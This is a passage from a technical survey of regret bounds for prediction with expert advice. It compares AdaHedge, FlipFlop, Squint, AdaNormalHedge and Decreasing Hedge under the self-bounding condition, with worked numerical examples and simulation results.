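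- *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (2026) studies a bandit problem in which the learner can see the losses of some options only by choosing others. The regret bound there contains C to the power 2/3, along with a factor that depends on log T.
- Shibukawa and Ito allow unbounded losses and assume only that the average of |ℓ_t(i)|^(1+ε) is finite, for some ε between 0 and 1. Their corruption term is proportional to C^(1/(1+ε)). This is the usual square root at ε = 1 and comes close to C itself when ε is near zero.

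### How T can return

The bound does not depend on T because the algorithm's guarantee depends on T only through S, and the self-bounding condition limits S. Bounded losses and full feedback make such a guarantee possible. When losses lie between 0 and 1, a learner with nearly all its weight on i* has nearly the same loss as i* in every round, so regret is small when S is small. With full feedback, the learner also loses no information by giving the other experts almost no weight. In a bandit problem it has to keep trying them, which is why log T reappears in the bound.

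Suppose first that the algorithm guarantees only R ≤ √(A·T) + B, with T in place of S. The condition then limits S but does not improve the regret bound, because S does not appear in it. In the running example at T = 10,000, Hedge tuned to a known horizon has a regret of at most 107. With C = 0, the condition implies that S, the total weight placed on experts other than the best one, is at most 1,073. This is about a tenth of T, but the regret bound still grows as √T.

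The same problem arises if any term of the guarantee does not shrink with S. Moulin and colleagues developed two algorithms for losses that have a bounded second moment but no upper limit. For one of them, the guarantee includes the square root of the summed squared differences between the learner's loss and an expert's loss, averaged over all experts. This average grows like √T even for a learner that always follows i*, because the other experts' losses still differ from its own. Moulin and colleagues could therefore prove only a bound of order √T for this algorithm, with or without a gap.

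Shibukawa and Ito's guarantee for one of their algorithms has a similar term. They construct self-bounding environments with C = 0 in which that algorithm's regret grows at least like log T when ε = 1 and at least like T^(1−ε) when ε is smaller, so the difficulty is not just a weakness of the proof.

B can also depend on T. Several older algorithms for losses of unknown size have guarantees that include the largest loss difference seen so far. This term is at most 1 for losses between 0 and 1, and researchers usually treat it as minor. Moulin and colleagues show that the expected largest loss can be at least ½√(NT) even when the second moment of every loss is at most 4. A bound with a constant leading term then still grows with √T.

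A log T term in A weakens the bound much less. The other algorithm of Moulin and colleagues keeps every expert's weight above 1/(NT), which replaces log N in A by log(NT). Its regret bound is of order θ log(NT)/Δ when C = 0, where θ is the bound on the second moment. In the running example, making this replacement in A and leaving everything else the same raises the bound at T = 10 million from 379 to about 2,960. This is still below the worst-case √(T log N) ≈ 4,800, and it increases by only about 370 each time T is multiplied by 10. Shibukawa and Ito remove the log T for a learner that knows ε and θ in advance, but it remains open whether a learner without that knowledge can also avoid it.

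The algorithm's guarantee still applies if the self-bounding condition fails or holds only with a very large C. S can then be as large as T, and the guarantee becomes √(A·T) + B. In the running example, this bound is 612 at T = 10,000, about four times the bound of 152 for Hedge with a decreasing learning rate.

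## Algorithms whose regret depends on the variance of the losses

The self-bounding condition removes T from the regret bound only for algorithms that guarantee R ≤ √(A·S) + B on any losses. One algorithm with such a guarantee dates from 2005, well before anyone had stated the condition. It was designed to replace T in the worst-case bound √(T log N) with a smaller quantity that depends on the actual losses.

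*Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz, 2008) classifies regret bounds by their main term. A zero-order bound depends only on T and the range of the losses. A first-order bound replaces T with a sum of losses, such as the total loss of the best expert. A second-order bound replaces T with a sum of squares, such as squared losses or variances.

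### Tuning Hedge to the variance

The variance of the losses in round t under the learner's weights is

v_t = Σ_i p_t(i) (ℓ_t(i) − ⟨p_t, ℓ_t⟩)².

This is the variance the learner's loss would have if it picked one expert at random with probabilities p_t. It is zero when all experts have the same loss or when one expert has all the weight. For losses between 0 and 1, it is at most ¼.

The analysis of Hedge compares the learner's loss with the mix loss m_t. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the difference by η/8 for any weights. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that it is also at most (e − 2)η v_t ≈ 0.72η v_t when η ≤ 1, where v_t is the variance of the experts' losses under the learner's weights. If one expert has 99% of the weight, v_t is at most 0.0099, so the difference is at most about 0.007η, compared with 0.125η from Hoeffding's lemma.

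With a constant rate η, the regret is therefore at most log N/η + 0.72η V_T, where V_T is the sum of the v_t. The best η is proportional to √(log N/V_T), but the learner does not know V_T in advance. It uses the variance accumulated so far:

η_t = min{1, 1.07 √(log N / V_{t−1})}.

For every sequence of losses between 0 and 1, Hedge with this rate satisfies

R_T ≤ 4√(V_T log N) + 2 log N + ½.

The learner can compute V_{t−1} from its past weights and the losses it has seen. It does not need to know T, but it does need to know the largest possible difference between two losses in a round, which is 1 here. In a variant for losses of unknown range, the learner uses the largest difference so far, rounded up to a power of two. The regret bound then has additive terms proportional to the largest difference, so this approach fails for unbounded losses.

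Since V_T ≤ T/4, the worst-case guarantee is 2√(T log N) plus the small terms. In the running example this is about 309 at T = 10,000, twice the bound for Hedge with a decreasing learning rate.

### From variance to weight off the best expert

V_T depends on the learner's own weights, so the bound is hard to interpret by itself. Three steps connect it to the weight off the best expert. They work for any expert i* and any losses between 0 and 1:

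1. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the average squared distance from any other point is at least as large. Choosing ℓ_t(i*) as that point gives v_t ≤ Σ_i p_t(i) (ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_t(i*))².
2. The term for i = i* is zero, so only the other experts contribute.
3. Each remaining squared difference is at most 1, so the sum is at most Σ_{i≠i*} p_t(i) = 1 − p_t(i*).

So v_t ≤ 1 − p_t(i*) in every round. Summing over rounds and taking expectations turns the second-order bound into R ≤ √(A·S) + B with A = 16 log N and B = 2 log N + ½. These values give the bound of 379 for the running example.

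Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues noted that the variance of the losses is at most their average squared distance from any number, which the analyst may choose in hindsight. They chose the midpoint between the smallest and largest loss of the round, which gave a bound that depends on the range of the losses in each round. Ito later applied the same inequality with the loss of the best expert, and got a bound that shrinks as the learner's weights concentrate on that expert.

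Not every second-order quantity shrinks in this way. To remove the learner's weights from their bound, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also derived one of order √(log N · L*(T − L*)/T), where L* is the total loss of the best expert. This bound is small when the best expert is almost always right or almost always wrong. But in the running example L* is about 0.3T, so the bound grows like √T even though the learner soon has nothing left to learn. Koolen and van Erven (2015), in *Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games*, make the same objection to an earlier bound based on how much each expert's loss varies over time, because that variance can grow in proportion to T even when the best expert is obvious.

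### AdaHedge

AdaHedge, by de Rooij and colleagues, sets its learning rate from the quantity that the variance only approximates. The difference between the learner's loss and the mix loss,

δ_t = ⟨p_t, ℓ_t⟩ − m_t,

is the mixability gap, which has no connection with the gap Δ between experts. Let D_t be the sum of the mixability gaps up to round t. As in the proof of Hedge's guarantee, the regret is at most log N/η_T + D_T when the learning rate never increases. The learner can compute D_t after each round, so AdaHedge balances the two terms directly:

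η_t = log N / D_{t−1}.

In the first round D_0 = 0 and the rate is infinite, but the weights are uniform because there are no past losses. By construction, log N/η_T equals D_{T−1}, so the regret is at most 2D_T.

To bound D_T, de Rooij and colleagues use an inequality that makes δ_t roughly η_t v_t/2 when η_t is small. When D grows by δ_t, its square grows by 2δ_t D_{t−1} + δ_t². Since D_{t−1} = log N/η_t, the first of these terms is about v_t log N, and D_T² is therefore about V_T log N. The exact version of the calculation gives

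R_T ≤ 2√(V_T log N) + (4/3) log N + 2.

With the linking inequality, A is 4 log N, a quarter of its earlier value. In the running example with C = 0, the regret bound falls from 379 to about 102, and it is smaller than the worst-case bound √(T log N) once T exceeds about 4,500, rather than 62,000. With C = 100, the regret bound falls from 459 to 160.

AdaHedge's learning rate nearly stops shrinking once the weights concentrate. If nearly all the weight is on one expert, v_t is close to zero, so δ_t is too, and D_t hardly grows. In the running example, the bound on regret implies that the expected value of S is at most about 1,020. The expected value of D_T is then at most about 51, and the expected learning rate stays above 0.045 however long the process runs. The schedule η_t = 2√(log N/t), by contrast, falls to 0.030 by round 10,000 and to 0.003 by round one million.

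The same mechanism can also work against the learner. If some early rounds are difficult, D_t rises and the learning rate falls. The weights become more even, which raises the variance in later rounds, and this lowers the rate further. De Rooij and colleagues call this a "nasty feedback loop" and show it in simulations with two experts over 1,000 rounds, where the losses alternate except that one expert slowly pulls ahead:

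- When the lead grew like t^0.4, the final losses were 492 and 508. The weights of AdaHedge did not concentrate, and its regret kept growing. Follow-the-Leader and Hedge with a constant rate of 1 both did very well.
- When the lead grew like t^0.6, the final losses were 468 and 532. AdaHedge concentrated on the better expert, and its regret stopped growing.

The weights concentrate on the best expert only if its lead in cumulative loss, multiplied by the learning rate, keeps growing. In difficult conditions the learning rate falls like 1/√t, so the lead must grow faster than √t. A constant gap is enough, since it gives a lead proportional to t. The self-bounding condition also limits the damage from difficult early rounds, because the regret bound still holds with those rounds counted in the corruption term C.

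AdaHedge needs no information about the range of the losses. Multiplying all losses by a positive constant multiplies D_t by that constant and divides η_t by it, so the weights stay the same. Adding a constant to every expert's loss in a round also leaves the weights unchanged.

### FlipFlop

Follow-the-Leader avoids the feedback loop because its learning rate is always infinite, but its regret can grow linearly in T on adversarial losses. FlipFlop, from the same paper, alternates between Follow-the-Leader and AdaHedge and keeps a separate running sum of mixability gaps for each.

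FlipFlop starts with Follow-the-Leader and switches to AdaHedge when the sum of the mixability gaps over the Follow-the-Leader rounds exceeds about 1.91 times the sum over the AdaHedge rounds. It switches back when the AdaHedge sum exceeds about 1.24 times the Follow-the-Leader sum. The weights always depend on the losses from all rounds, so a switch changes only the learning rate.

Neither sum can grow much larger than the other, so FlipFlop has two guarantees. Its regret is at most 4.64 plus 5.64 times the regret of Follow-the-Leader, and it is also at most 5.64√(log N · L*(T − L*)/T) plus terms of order log N. The first guarantee covers cases where the self-bounding condition does not help. In the earlier example of a lead that grows through alternating wins and losses, Follow-the-Leader has a regret of ½, so FlipFlop has a regret of at most 7.5.

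FlipFlop also satisfies R ≤ √(A·S) + B, with A about 32 log N, eight times the value for AdaHedge. This bound follows from the lemmas of de Rooij and colleagues together with the linking inequality. The larger constant comes from protecting against both failures, and the extra regret did appear in their simulations.

### A separate learning rate for each expert

The variance v_t is the same whichever expert the learner is compared with. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, wanted a bound that is smaller for experts that are easier to compete with. They used the learner's excess loss relative to expert i,

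r_t(i) = ⟨p_t, ℓ_t⟩ − ℓ_t(i),

and its sum of squares over all rounds, Q_T(i) = Σ_t r_t(i)². The aim was a regret of order √(Q_T(i) log N) against every expert i at once.

A single learning rate is hard to tune for this purpose because the best rate depends on the sum of squares for the best expert. That sum can jump up or down whenever a different expert takes the lead, but standard methods of tuning a rate over time require a quantity that only grows. Researchers had called this the problem of "impossible tunings".

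Gaillard and colleagues avoid it by giving every expert its own rate η_i ≤ ½. Their basic algorithm, ML-Prod, starts with w_0(i) = 1/N and repeats two steps:

- choose p_t(i) proportional to η_i w_{t−1}(i);
- after seeing the losses, set w_t(i) = w_{t−1}(i)(1 + η_i r_t(i)).

The w_t(i) always add up to 1. Their sum changes in round t by Σ_i η_i w_{t−1}(i) r_t(i), which is proportional to Σ_i p_t(i) r_t(i). That is the learner's loss minus itself, or zero. So no w_T(i) can exceed 1, and its logarithm is at most zero. Since log(1 + x) ≥ x − x² for x ≥ −½,

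0 ≥ log w_T(i) ≥ −log N + η_i R_T(i) − η_i² Q_T(i),

where R_T(i) is the regret against expert i. Dividing by η_i gives R_T(i) ≤ log N/η_i + η_i Q_T(i), and the best choice of η_i makes the right side 2√(Q_T(i) log N).

The learner does not know Q_T(i) in advance, so the full algorithm, Adapt-ML-Prod, uses

η_t(i) = min{½, √(log N / (1 + Q_t(i)))}

to choose the weights for round t + 1. After each update it also raises w_t(i) to the power η_t(i)/η_{t−1}(i), to account for the change of rate. Because this power differs between experts, the w_t(i) no longer add up to exactly 1. Their sum can grow slowly, and this adds a term of order log log T to the log N in the regret bound. Restarting the algorithm whenever one of the N sums doubles would have multiplied the bound by about √(N log T).

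Luo and Schapire, whose algorithm has a similar term, treat log log T as nearly constant. It is still below 4 when T is the number of microseconds since the Big Bang.

### The argument of 2014

Excess losses satisfy the same linking inequality as the variance. The sum in the first of the three steps equals v_t + r_t(i*)², so both v_t and r_t(i*)² are at most 1 − p_t(i*). Gaillard and colleagues used this in a theorem about losses with a gap. They assumed that the loss vectors are independent and that in every round each other expert's expected loss exceeds that of i* by at least α (Δ here). The distribution of the losses may change from round to round.

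Their proof has the same structure as Ito's later proof for self-bounding environments. The linking inequality implies that the expectation of Q_T(i*) is at most S, so an algorithm with regret at most √(A·Q_T(i*)) + B satisfies the first premise. The second premise, R ≥ ΔS, follows from the gap, and the resulting bound is the same as the one from the self-bounding condition with C = 0.

Gaillard and colleagues had the core of the argument for experts in 2014, before the self-bounding condition was named. They derived the inequality R ≥ ΔS from the assumption that the losses are independent and have a gap. Zimmert and Seldin later made this inequality, with an added corruption level C, the definition of the condition, so independence was no longer required.

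A 2011 version of AdaHedge already had bounded regret under the same assumption, but its bound was proportional to N and the proof relied on details of the algorithm. The 2014 theorem of Gaillard and colleagues requires nothing of an algorithm except a second-order bound, so Ito could apply the same reasoning to the algorithm of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues.

The theorem also gives a high-probability bound, which the self-bounding condition does not provide. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret exceeds the bound on its expectation by at most a term of order √(log N log(1/δ))/Δ, ignoring a very slowly growing factor. The proof uses the gap in each round to control random fluctuations, whereas the self-bounding condition restricts only an expectation.

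### Squint

Squint, by Koolen and van Erven, keeps the sums R_T(i) and Q_T(i) for each expert but does not choose a learning rate. It averages over all rates between 0 and ½:

p_{T+1}(i) ∝ π(i) ∫ η exp(η R_T(i) − η² Q_T(i)) γ(η) dη,

where π(i) is the learner's initial weight on expert i and γ is a distribution over learning rates.

These weights ensure that the average of exp(η R_T(i) − η² Q_T(i)) over π and γ never rises above 1, its value at the start. If γ put all its mass on a single rate η, this would give R_T(i) ≤ log(1/π(i))/η + η Q_T(i), the same inequality as for ML-Prod. Since the best rate is unknown, γ has to put enough mass near it, wherever it lies. Koolen and van Erven compare three choices:

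- A uniform γ gives a simple formula for the weights but adds a term of order log Q_T(i) to log N.
- A density proportional to 1/(η log²η) reduces that term to log log Q_T(i), but they found no efficient way to compute the weights.
- A density proportional to 1/η gives every interval from η/2 to η the same mass. Its total mass is infinite, but the factor η in the formula for the weights cancels 1/η, so the weights are still well defined. They have a closed formula in terms of the error function, and the extra term is of order log log T.

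Squint also has a quantile bound, which helps when many experts are good. The regret against the average of a group of experts depends on log(1/π), where π is now the group's total initial weight. Suppose a million experts are versions of one forecasting model with different settings, and the best 1% are all nearly as good as the very best. The bound then contains log 100 ≈ 4.6 instead of log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8, but it applies to regret against the group's average rather than its best member. When the experts in the group are equally good, the gap Δ is still zero, so this improvement cannot be used with the self-bounding condition.

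### AdaNormalHedge

Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, obtain a similar guarantee without squares. For each expert, AdaNormalHedge keeps the regret R_T(i) and the sum U_T(i) of the absolute excess losses |r_t(i)|. With F(R, U) = exp(max(R, 0)²/(3U)), the weight on expert i in the next round is proportional to

F(R_T(i) + 1, U_T(i) + 1) − F(R_T(i) − 1, U_T(i) + 1).

An expert gets no weight once its total loss exceeds the learner's by 1 or more, because both terms in the weight formula then equal 1. If there is a gap between the best expert and the rest, every other expert's total loss eventually exceeds the learner's by at least that much, so its weight becomes exactly zero.

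With equal initial weights, the regret against any single expert i is at most

√(3 U_T(i) (log N + log(5/2 + (3/2) log(1 + T)) + 1)).

With a gap, a bound in terms of U_T(i) is just as useful as the bounds for Adapt-ML-Prod and Squint, even though U_T(i) is never smaller than Q_T(i). The learner's loss can differ from that of i* only through the weight it puts on other experts, so |r_t(i*)| ≤ 1 − p_t(i*), and the expected value of U_T(i*) is at most S. Luo and Schapire restate the theorem of Gaillard and colleagues so that it requires only a bound in terms of U_T(i).

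AdaNormalHedge does not need to know the number of experts, so new ones can join at any time. Luo and Schapire use this property to handle a best expert that changes over time, a case the self-bounding condition does not handle well. In every round they add a new copy of each expert, which counts losses only from that round on. If the T rounds divide into K stretches, each with its own best expert and a gap of at least Δ, the regret against the best sequence of K experts is of order K log(NT)/Δ, up to log log terms. The algorithm does not need to know K or when the changes occur.

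The number of copies grows with time, so round t takes about N·t operations. A method that keeps only some of the copies reduces this to about N log t, but it can increase the regret by a factor of up to √(log T).

### What each method needs

All six basic algorithms, like ordinary Hedge, take a number of operations per round proportional to N. They differ in what they store, what the learner must know beforehand, and the constants in their guarantees. The last two columns of the table give the regret bound in the running example with C = 0, obtained by solving the quadratic with each algorithm's A and B.

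| Algorithm | What it stores besides total losses or regrets | What the learner must know | Bound at T = 10,000 | Bound at T = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge tuned to past variance | one sum of variances | range of the losses | 379 | 379 |
| AdaHedge | one sum of mixability gaps | nothing about the losses | 102 | 102 |
| FlipFlop | two sums of mixability gaps | nothing about the losses | 764 | 764 |
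| Adapt-ML-Prod | a weight and a sum of squares per expert | range of the losses | 476 | 522 |
| Squint, density 1/η | a sum of squares per expert | range of the losses | 375 | 408 |
| AdaNormalHedge | a sum of absolute values per expert | range of the losses | 183 | 198 |

The bounds for the last three algorithms grow with T because of the log log T term, but multiplying T by 1,000 raises them by only about 10%. The order of the algorithms in the table depends as much on how tight the proofs are as on the algorithms themselves. For example, AdaHedge has the smallest bound here, but it did worse than FlipFlop in the simulation with a slowly growing lead.

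Squint evaluates the error function for every expert in every round, and its formula must be computed with some care to avoid rounding errors. The three algorithms that track excess losses for each expert assume that the losses lie between 0 and 1, so the learner has to rescale them first. AdaHedge does this automatically. In 2015, Koolen and van Erven left open how to make Squint do the same, and they knew of no lower bounds on regret in terms of Q_T(i).

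## Hedge with a decreasing learning rate

The algorithms of the previous section adjust their learning rates or weights using a variance or a sum of squares computed from the losses so far. The schedule η_t = 2√(log N/t) depends only on the number of experts N and the round t, and is designed to keep regret below √(T log N) on arbitrary losses. Mourtada and Gaïffas proved that Hedge with this schedule, which they call Decreasing Hedge, also has bounded pseudo-regret when the losses are i.i.d. with a gap. Ito later proved a bound of the same order for every self-bounding environment.

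### What researchers expected of worst-case tuning

Before 2019, researchers generally assumed that a learning rate tuned for the worst case would do badly on easy losses. De Rooij and colleagues wrote that algorithms designed to match the worst-case lower bound, such as Hedge, typically have regret of order √T even on easy data. The same group had earlier given this as their reason for developing the first version of AdaHedge, in *Adaptive Hedge* (van Erven, Koolen and colleagues, 2011).

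Bounded regret seemed to require a learning rate that stays above a fixed level, because the first term of the standard guarantee, log N/η_T, grows without limit as the rate falls toward zero. AdaHedge's rate does stay above a fixed level on losses with a gap.

An early simulation suggested otherwise. Van Erven and colleagues simulated an older version of Hedge that resets its learning rate every round according to the best expert's total loss so far, and noted that nobody had studied its behaviour on easy problems. In a run of 10,000 rounds with four experts, whose probabilities of loss 1 were 0.35, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5, its regret appeared to stay bounded. The best expert's total loss grows in proportion to t here, so this learning rate also falls like 1/√t.

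Mourtada and Gaïffas observed that researchers had concentrated on new adaptive algorithms and had not analysed "conservative" ones in favourable conditions. They called their result surprising at first sight.

### A bound for independent losses

Suppose that N ≥ 3 and that the loss vectors are i.i.d. with a gap Δ. Mourtada and Gaïffas proved that Decreasing Hedge then satisfies, for every T,

R̄_T ≤ (4 log N + 25)/Δ.

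The algorithm does not need to know Δ. In the example with ten experts and Δ = 0.1, the bound is about 342. Once T ≥ 4 log N/Δ², the expected regret is at most 1.1/Δ larger, or 11 in the example.

The learning rate can fall towards zero without harm because Hedge's weights depend on the product of the learning rate and the lead in total loss. The best expert's lead grows like Δt while the learning rate falls like 1/√t, so the product grows like √t. In round 10,000 of the running example, the best expert leads each runner-up by about 1,000 and the learning rate is about 0.03. The product is about 30, so each runner-up has about e^(−30), or 10^(−13), of the best expert's weight.

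The proof splits time at t₀ = 8 log N/Δ², which is about 1,842 rounds in the example. Up to t₀, random variation in the losses can still make another expert look best, so the proof uses the worst-case bound. The regret over these rounds is at most √(t₀ log N) = 2√2 log N/Δ, or about 65 in the example.

After t₀, the expected regret of a round is the sum over the other experts of Δ_i times the expected weight on expert i. An expert can still hold noticeable weight for either of two reasons:

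- **Chance.** The best expert may lead expert i by less than half the expected amount Δ_i t. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most about exp(−tΔ_i²/8).
- **Slow weights.** If the lead is at least Δ_i t/2, the weight on expert i is at most exp(−η_t Δ_i t/2), which is about exp(−Δ_i √(t log N)). The exact version in the proof has √(t log N/2) in place of √(t log N).

Summing these contributions over all the other experts introduces a factor of N, which would lead to a bound proportional to N/Δ. The choice of t₀ removes this factor because, at that round, exp(−tΔ²/8) has fallen to 1/N and exp(−Δ√(t log N/2)) to 1/N². The first exponential cancels the factor of N exactly, and the second needs only half of its exponent to cancel it.

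The remaining terms shrink fast enough that their sums are finite. The chance term adds up to about 8/Δ and the slow-weights term to at most 16/Δ, or 80 and 160 in the example. Adding the 65 from before t₀ gives a total of about 305. The theorem uses rounder constants, which raise the total to 342.

The best expert's lead becomes reliable after about log N/Δ² rounds. With a learning rate of order √(log N/t), the total weight on the other experts also starts to vanish after about log N/Δ² rounds, whatever the value of Δ. Without the √(log N) factor, at a rate of 1/√t, that weight would take about log²N/Δ² rounds to vanish, and the learner would keep following worse experts long after it could have identified the best one from the losses.

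Decreasing Hedge satisfies both the new bound and the worst-case bound √(T log N). In the running example, the new bound is smaller only after about 51,000 rounds. Nearly three quarters of the new bound's value of 342 comes from the term 25/Δ, which does not depend on the number of experts.

### Ito's proof from the self-bounding condition

The two-phase proof needs independence to show that the best expert's lead grows steadily. Ito's proof instead bounds how much regret each unit of weight on the other experts can add. This bound decreases over time, and the proof does not track the lead.

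Ito uses the rate η_t = √(8 log N/t), which is √2 times the rate above. The starting point is another description of Hedge. Its weights minimise the average past loss of the mixture minus H(p)/η_t, where

H(p) = Σ_i p(i) log(1/p(i))

is the entropy of the weights. Entropy equals log N when the weights are uniform and zero when one expert has all the weight. Besides a fixed starting cost, the regret bound then has two costs in each round:

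- The learner overreacts to noise. Once η_t ≤ 1, this costs at most (e − 2)η_t(1 − p_t(i*)), much like the variance term in the previous section.
- The learning rate falls, which pulls the weights back towards uniform. This costs (1/η_{t+1} − 1/η_t) H(p_{t+1}), the entropy penalty.

The usual analysis replaces the entropy by its maximum, log N, in every round. The penalties then add up to about log N/η_T, the term that grows like √T. Ito uses a sharper inequality:

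H(p) ≤ (1 − p(i*)) (1 + log((N − 1)/(1 − p(i*)))).

If the best of ten experts has 99% of the weight, the entropy is at most 0.078, compared with log N ≈ 2.3. The entropy penalty therefore nearly disappears once the weights concentrate.

Write x_t = 1 − p_t(i*) for the weight off the best expert in round t. For any losses between 0 and 1, Ito obtains

R_T ≤ 32 log N + √(8 log N) Σ_t (x_t/√t) (1 + log(1/x_t)/(16 log N)).

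Ignoring the last factor, each unit of weight off i* in round t adds at most √(8 log N/t) to the regret. In the running example, this bound is 0.43 in round 100 and 0.043 in round 10,000. The self-bounding condition requires each unit to add at least Δ = 0.1 on average, up to the total allowance C. Both bounds can hold only if the learner puts little weight on the other experts in late rounds.

The identity R = 2R − R turns this into a bound. Applying the upper bound to 2R and the condition to −R gives

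R̄_T ≤ 64 log N + C + E[Σ_t x_t (2√(8 log N/t) − Δ)].

The bracket is positive only while t is below 32 log N/Δ², about 7,368 rounds in the example. Later rounds cannot increase the sum, so the bound stops growing. Even if the learner put all its weight on other experts before that point, the sum would be at most 32 log N/Δ.

The omitted factor has little effect. It increases the penalty when x_t is tiny, but only doubles it when x_t = N^(−16), which is 10^(−16) for ten experts. Ito shows that, with this factor included, the contributions of late rounds shrink exponentially in √t instead of being exactly zero.

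Choosing the best multiplier λ in place of 1 reduces the dependence on C to a square root, and Ito's theorem reads

R̄_T ≤ 33 + 100 log N/Δ + 10√(C log N/Δ).

One step of the published proof drops a factor of log N, so the constant 33 should be a multiple of log N. The correction does not change the order of the bound, because log N is at most (log N)/Δ.

The constants are much larger than in the two-phase proof. With C = 0, the bound in the running example is about 2,336, which is smaller than √(T log N) only after about 2.4 million rounds. However, the theorem covers every environment that satisfies the self-bounding condition.

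### Constant rates and restarts

Two variants of Hedge match the worst-case guarantee of Decreasing Hedge up to a constant factor, but their regret grows like √T even on the easiest losses. The first uses a constant learning rate c₀√(log N/T), which requires knowing the horizon T in advance. The second uses the doubling trick. It restarts at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time discarding all past losses and setting a constant rate based on the length of the new block.

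Mourtada and Gaïffas analyzed Hedge with a constant learning rate and with the doubling trick on losses with no randomness. Expert 1 always has loss 0 and every other expert always has loss 1, so Δ = 1 and the self-bounding condition holds with C = 0. They proved that, for large T, the regret is at least √(T log N)/(3c₀) with the constant rate and at least √(T log N)/(6c₀) with the doubling trick.

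With a constant rate, the total weight on the other experts after t rounds is

(N − 1)e^(−ηt) / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−ηt)).

Take N = 10, T = 10,000 and c₀ = √8, so that η ≈ 0.043. Suppose expert 1 never has a loss and the other nine have loss 1 in every round. After 50 rounds, those nine still hold 51% of the weight. The regret over all 10,000 rounds is about log N/η, or 54. If the horizon is one million rounds, the learning rate is a tenth as large and the regret is about 537. For any fixed T, the regret levels off at a value proportional to √T.

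Decreasing Hedge starts with a learning rate of about 3 and moves most of its weight to expert 1 within a few rounds. Its regret on the same losses is about 1.8, regardless of the horizon.

The doubling trick does worse than the constant rate because each restart returns the weights to uniform, so the learner has to find expert 1 again. Its regret is about 170 after 10,000 rounds and about 1,330 after one million.

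With a constant rate, the self-bounding condition therefore limits S without improving the regret bound because of a weakness in the algorithm, not only in the proof. Mourtada and Gaïffas recommend the decreasing schedule even when T is known. Its worst-case bound is √2 times that of the constant rate, but its regret stays bounded when there is a gap.

### A leader whose total lead keeps growing

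Hedge sees only total losses, so its regret can be small whenever the best expert's total lead is large enough. A second theorem of Mourtada and Gaïffas states this without any assumption about randomness. Suppose that from some round τ₀ onwards, the total loss of every other expert exceeds that of i* by at least Δt. Consider any version of Hedge whose learning rate is always at least c₀√(log N/t) and whose regret never exceeds c₁√(T log N). Then

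R_T ≤ c₁√(τ₀ log N) + (c₂ log N + c₃ log(1/Δ) + c₄)/Δ,

where c₂ = c₁ + √8/c₀, c₃ = √8/c₀ and c₄ = 16/c₀². For Decreasing Hedge, c₀ = 2 and c₁ = 1, so the other constants are about 2.4, 1.4 and 4. The theorem also applies to versions of Hedge that tune their rates to past losses, because these rates are at least as large.

The proof has the same two phases as before, but it does not have to bound the effect of chance because the lead is an assumption. The theorem covers the alternating losses with differences of +1 and −0.8, for which the self-bounding condition gave no useful bound.

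The theorem also comes close to Ito's result when the losses are fixed in advance. If the total shortfall is at most C, the best expert's lead after t rounds is at least Δt − C, which is at least Δt/2 from round 2C/Δ onwards. The theorem's first term is then √(2C log N/Δ), which again grows with the square root of the corruption C.

For random losses, Mourtada and Gaïffas assume only that every other expert's conditional expected loss exceeds that of i* by at least Δ in each round. From some random round onward, the best expert's lead then stays above Δt/2. The expected value of that round is at most 1 + 8(log N + 1)/Δ², or about 2,640 in the running example. Combining this with the theorem bounds the pseudo-regret in that example by about 371, and the regret is at most about 414 with probability 99%.

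This bound has a term of order log(1/Δ)/Δ that Ito's bound lacks, but its constants are so much smaller that, for ten experts and C = 0, Ito's bound is tighter only when Δ is below about 10^(−30).

*From Many Models, One* extends the analysis to losses that are correlated over time, as economic data usually are. It assumes that the losses have a stable distribution and that the influence of past rounds fades quickly enough, a property called φ-mixing. The gap need only hold between long-run average losses, so in some rounds a different expert may have the lowest expected loss given the past. This could make C in the self-bounding condition grow in proportion to T.

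The expected regret of Decreasing Hedge still does not grow with T. However, the bound contains a term of order 1/Δ² instead of 1/Δ, and in the running example it exceeds 8,000 even with no dependence. In the paper's simulations, where each loss depended partly on the one before, the strength of this dependence barely affected the average regret, so the bound is probably far from tight.

### Simulations

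Mourtada and Gaïffas compared Decreasing Hedge with a constant rate, the doubling trick, AdaHedge and Follow-the-Leader on four sets of losses. For the three random sets, they averaged the results over 50 runs.

In the first case, the running example, Decreasing Hedge had small, constant regret, close to that of AdaHedge and Follow-the-Leader. Hedge with a constant learning rate or the doubling trick had larger regret, of order √T.

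In the second case, two experts tied for best with mean loss 0.5, and the other eight had mean loss 0.7. Since Δ = 0, the theorem for i.i.d. losses does not apply. Every algorithm had regret of order √T, because one of the tied experts always finishes ahead by chance. This effect alone accounts for ½√(T/π), or about 28 after 10,000 rounds. Decreasing Hedge, AdaHedge and Follow-the-Leader did better than the other two because they quickly moved weight away from the eight worse experts.

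AdaHedge did better in the third case, where the best expert had a mean loss of 0.04, four experts had 0.08 and five had 0.5. When the leading experts rarely have large losses, their relative performance is less noisy and a higher learning rate is safe. AdaHedge adjusts its rate to the observed losses, while Decreasing Hedge lowers its rate regardless of them. This puts Decreasing Hedge at a greater disadvantage when the best experts' losses are strongly correlated.

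The fourth case was deterministic, with three experts. Expert 3 had a loss of ¾ in every round. After the first round, experts 1 and 2 took turns having a loss of 1 until round 79, and the first round's losses ensured that the leader was always the next to have a loss of 1. From round 80 onwards, expert 1 had no loss and expert 2 had a loss of 1 in every round. Follow-the-Leader chose the wrong expert in every round from 2 to 80 and ended with a regret of about 40. The constant rate and the doubling trick did better than Follow-the-Leader during the alternation, but their regret grew like √T afterwards.

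The theorem about growing leads applies to this last case with many choices of Δ and τ₀. Mourtada and Gaïffas give Δ = 0.04, for which the lead is large enough from round 83 and the bound for Decreasing Hedge is about 290. With Δ = 0.5, the lead is large enough only from round 159, but the bound falls to about 29. The algorithm uses neither Δ nor τ₀, so the smaller bound applies.

Decreasing Hedge did less well in a test on real data. *From Many Models, One* combined forecasts of quarterly US economic growth over 48 quarters, using 16 different ensembles of 1,000 models each. Decreasing Hedge had a lower squared error than a simple average of the forecasts for all 16 ensembles. However, AdaHedge beat Decreasing Hedge for all 16, and Follow-the-Leader beat it for 11.

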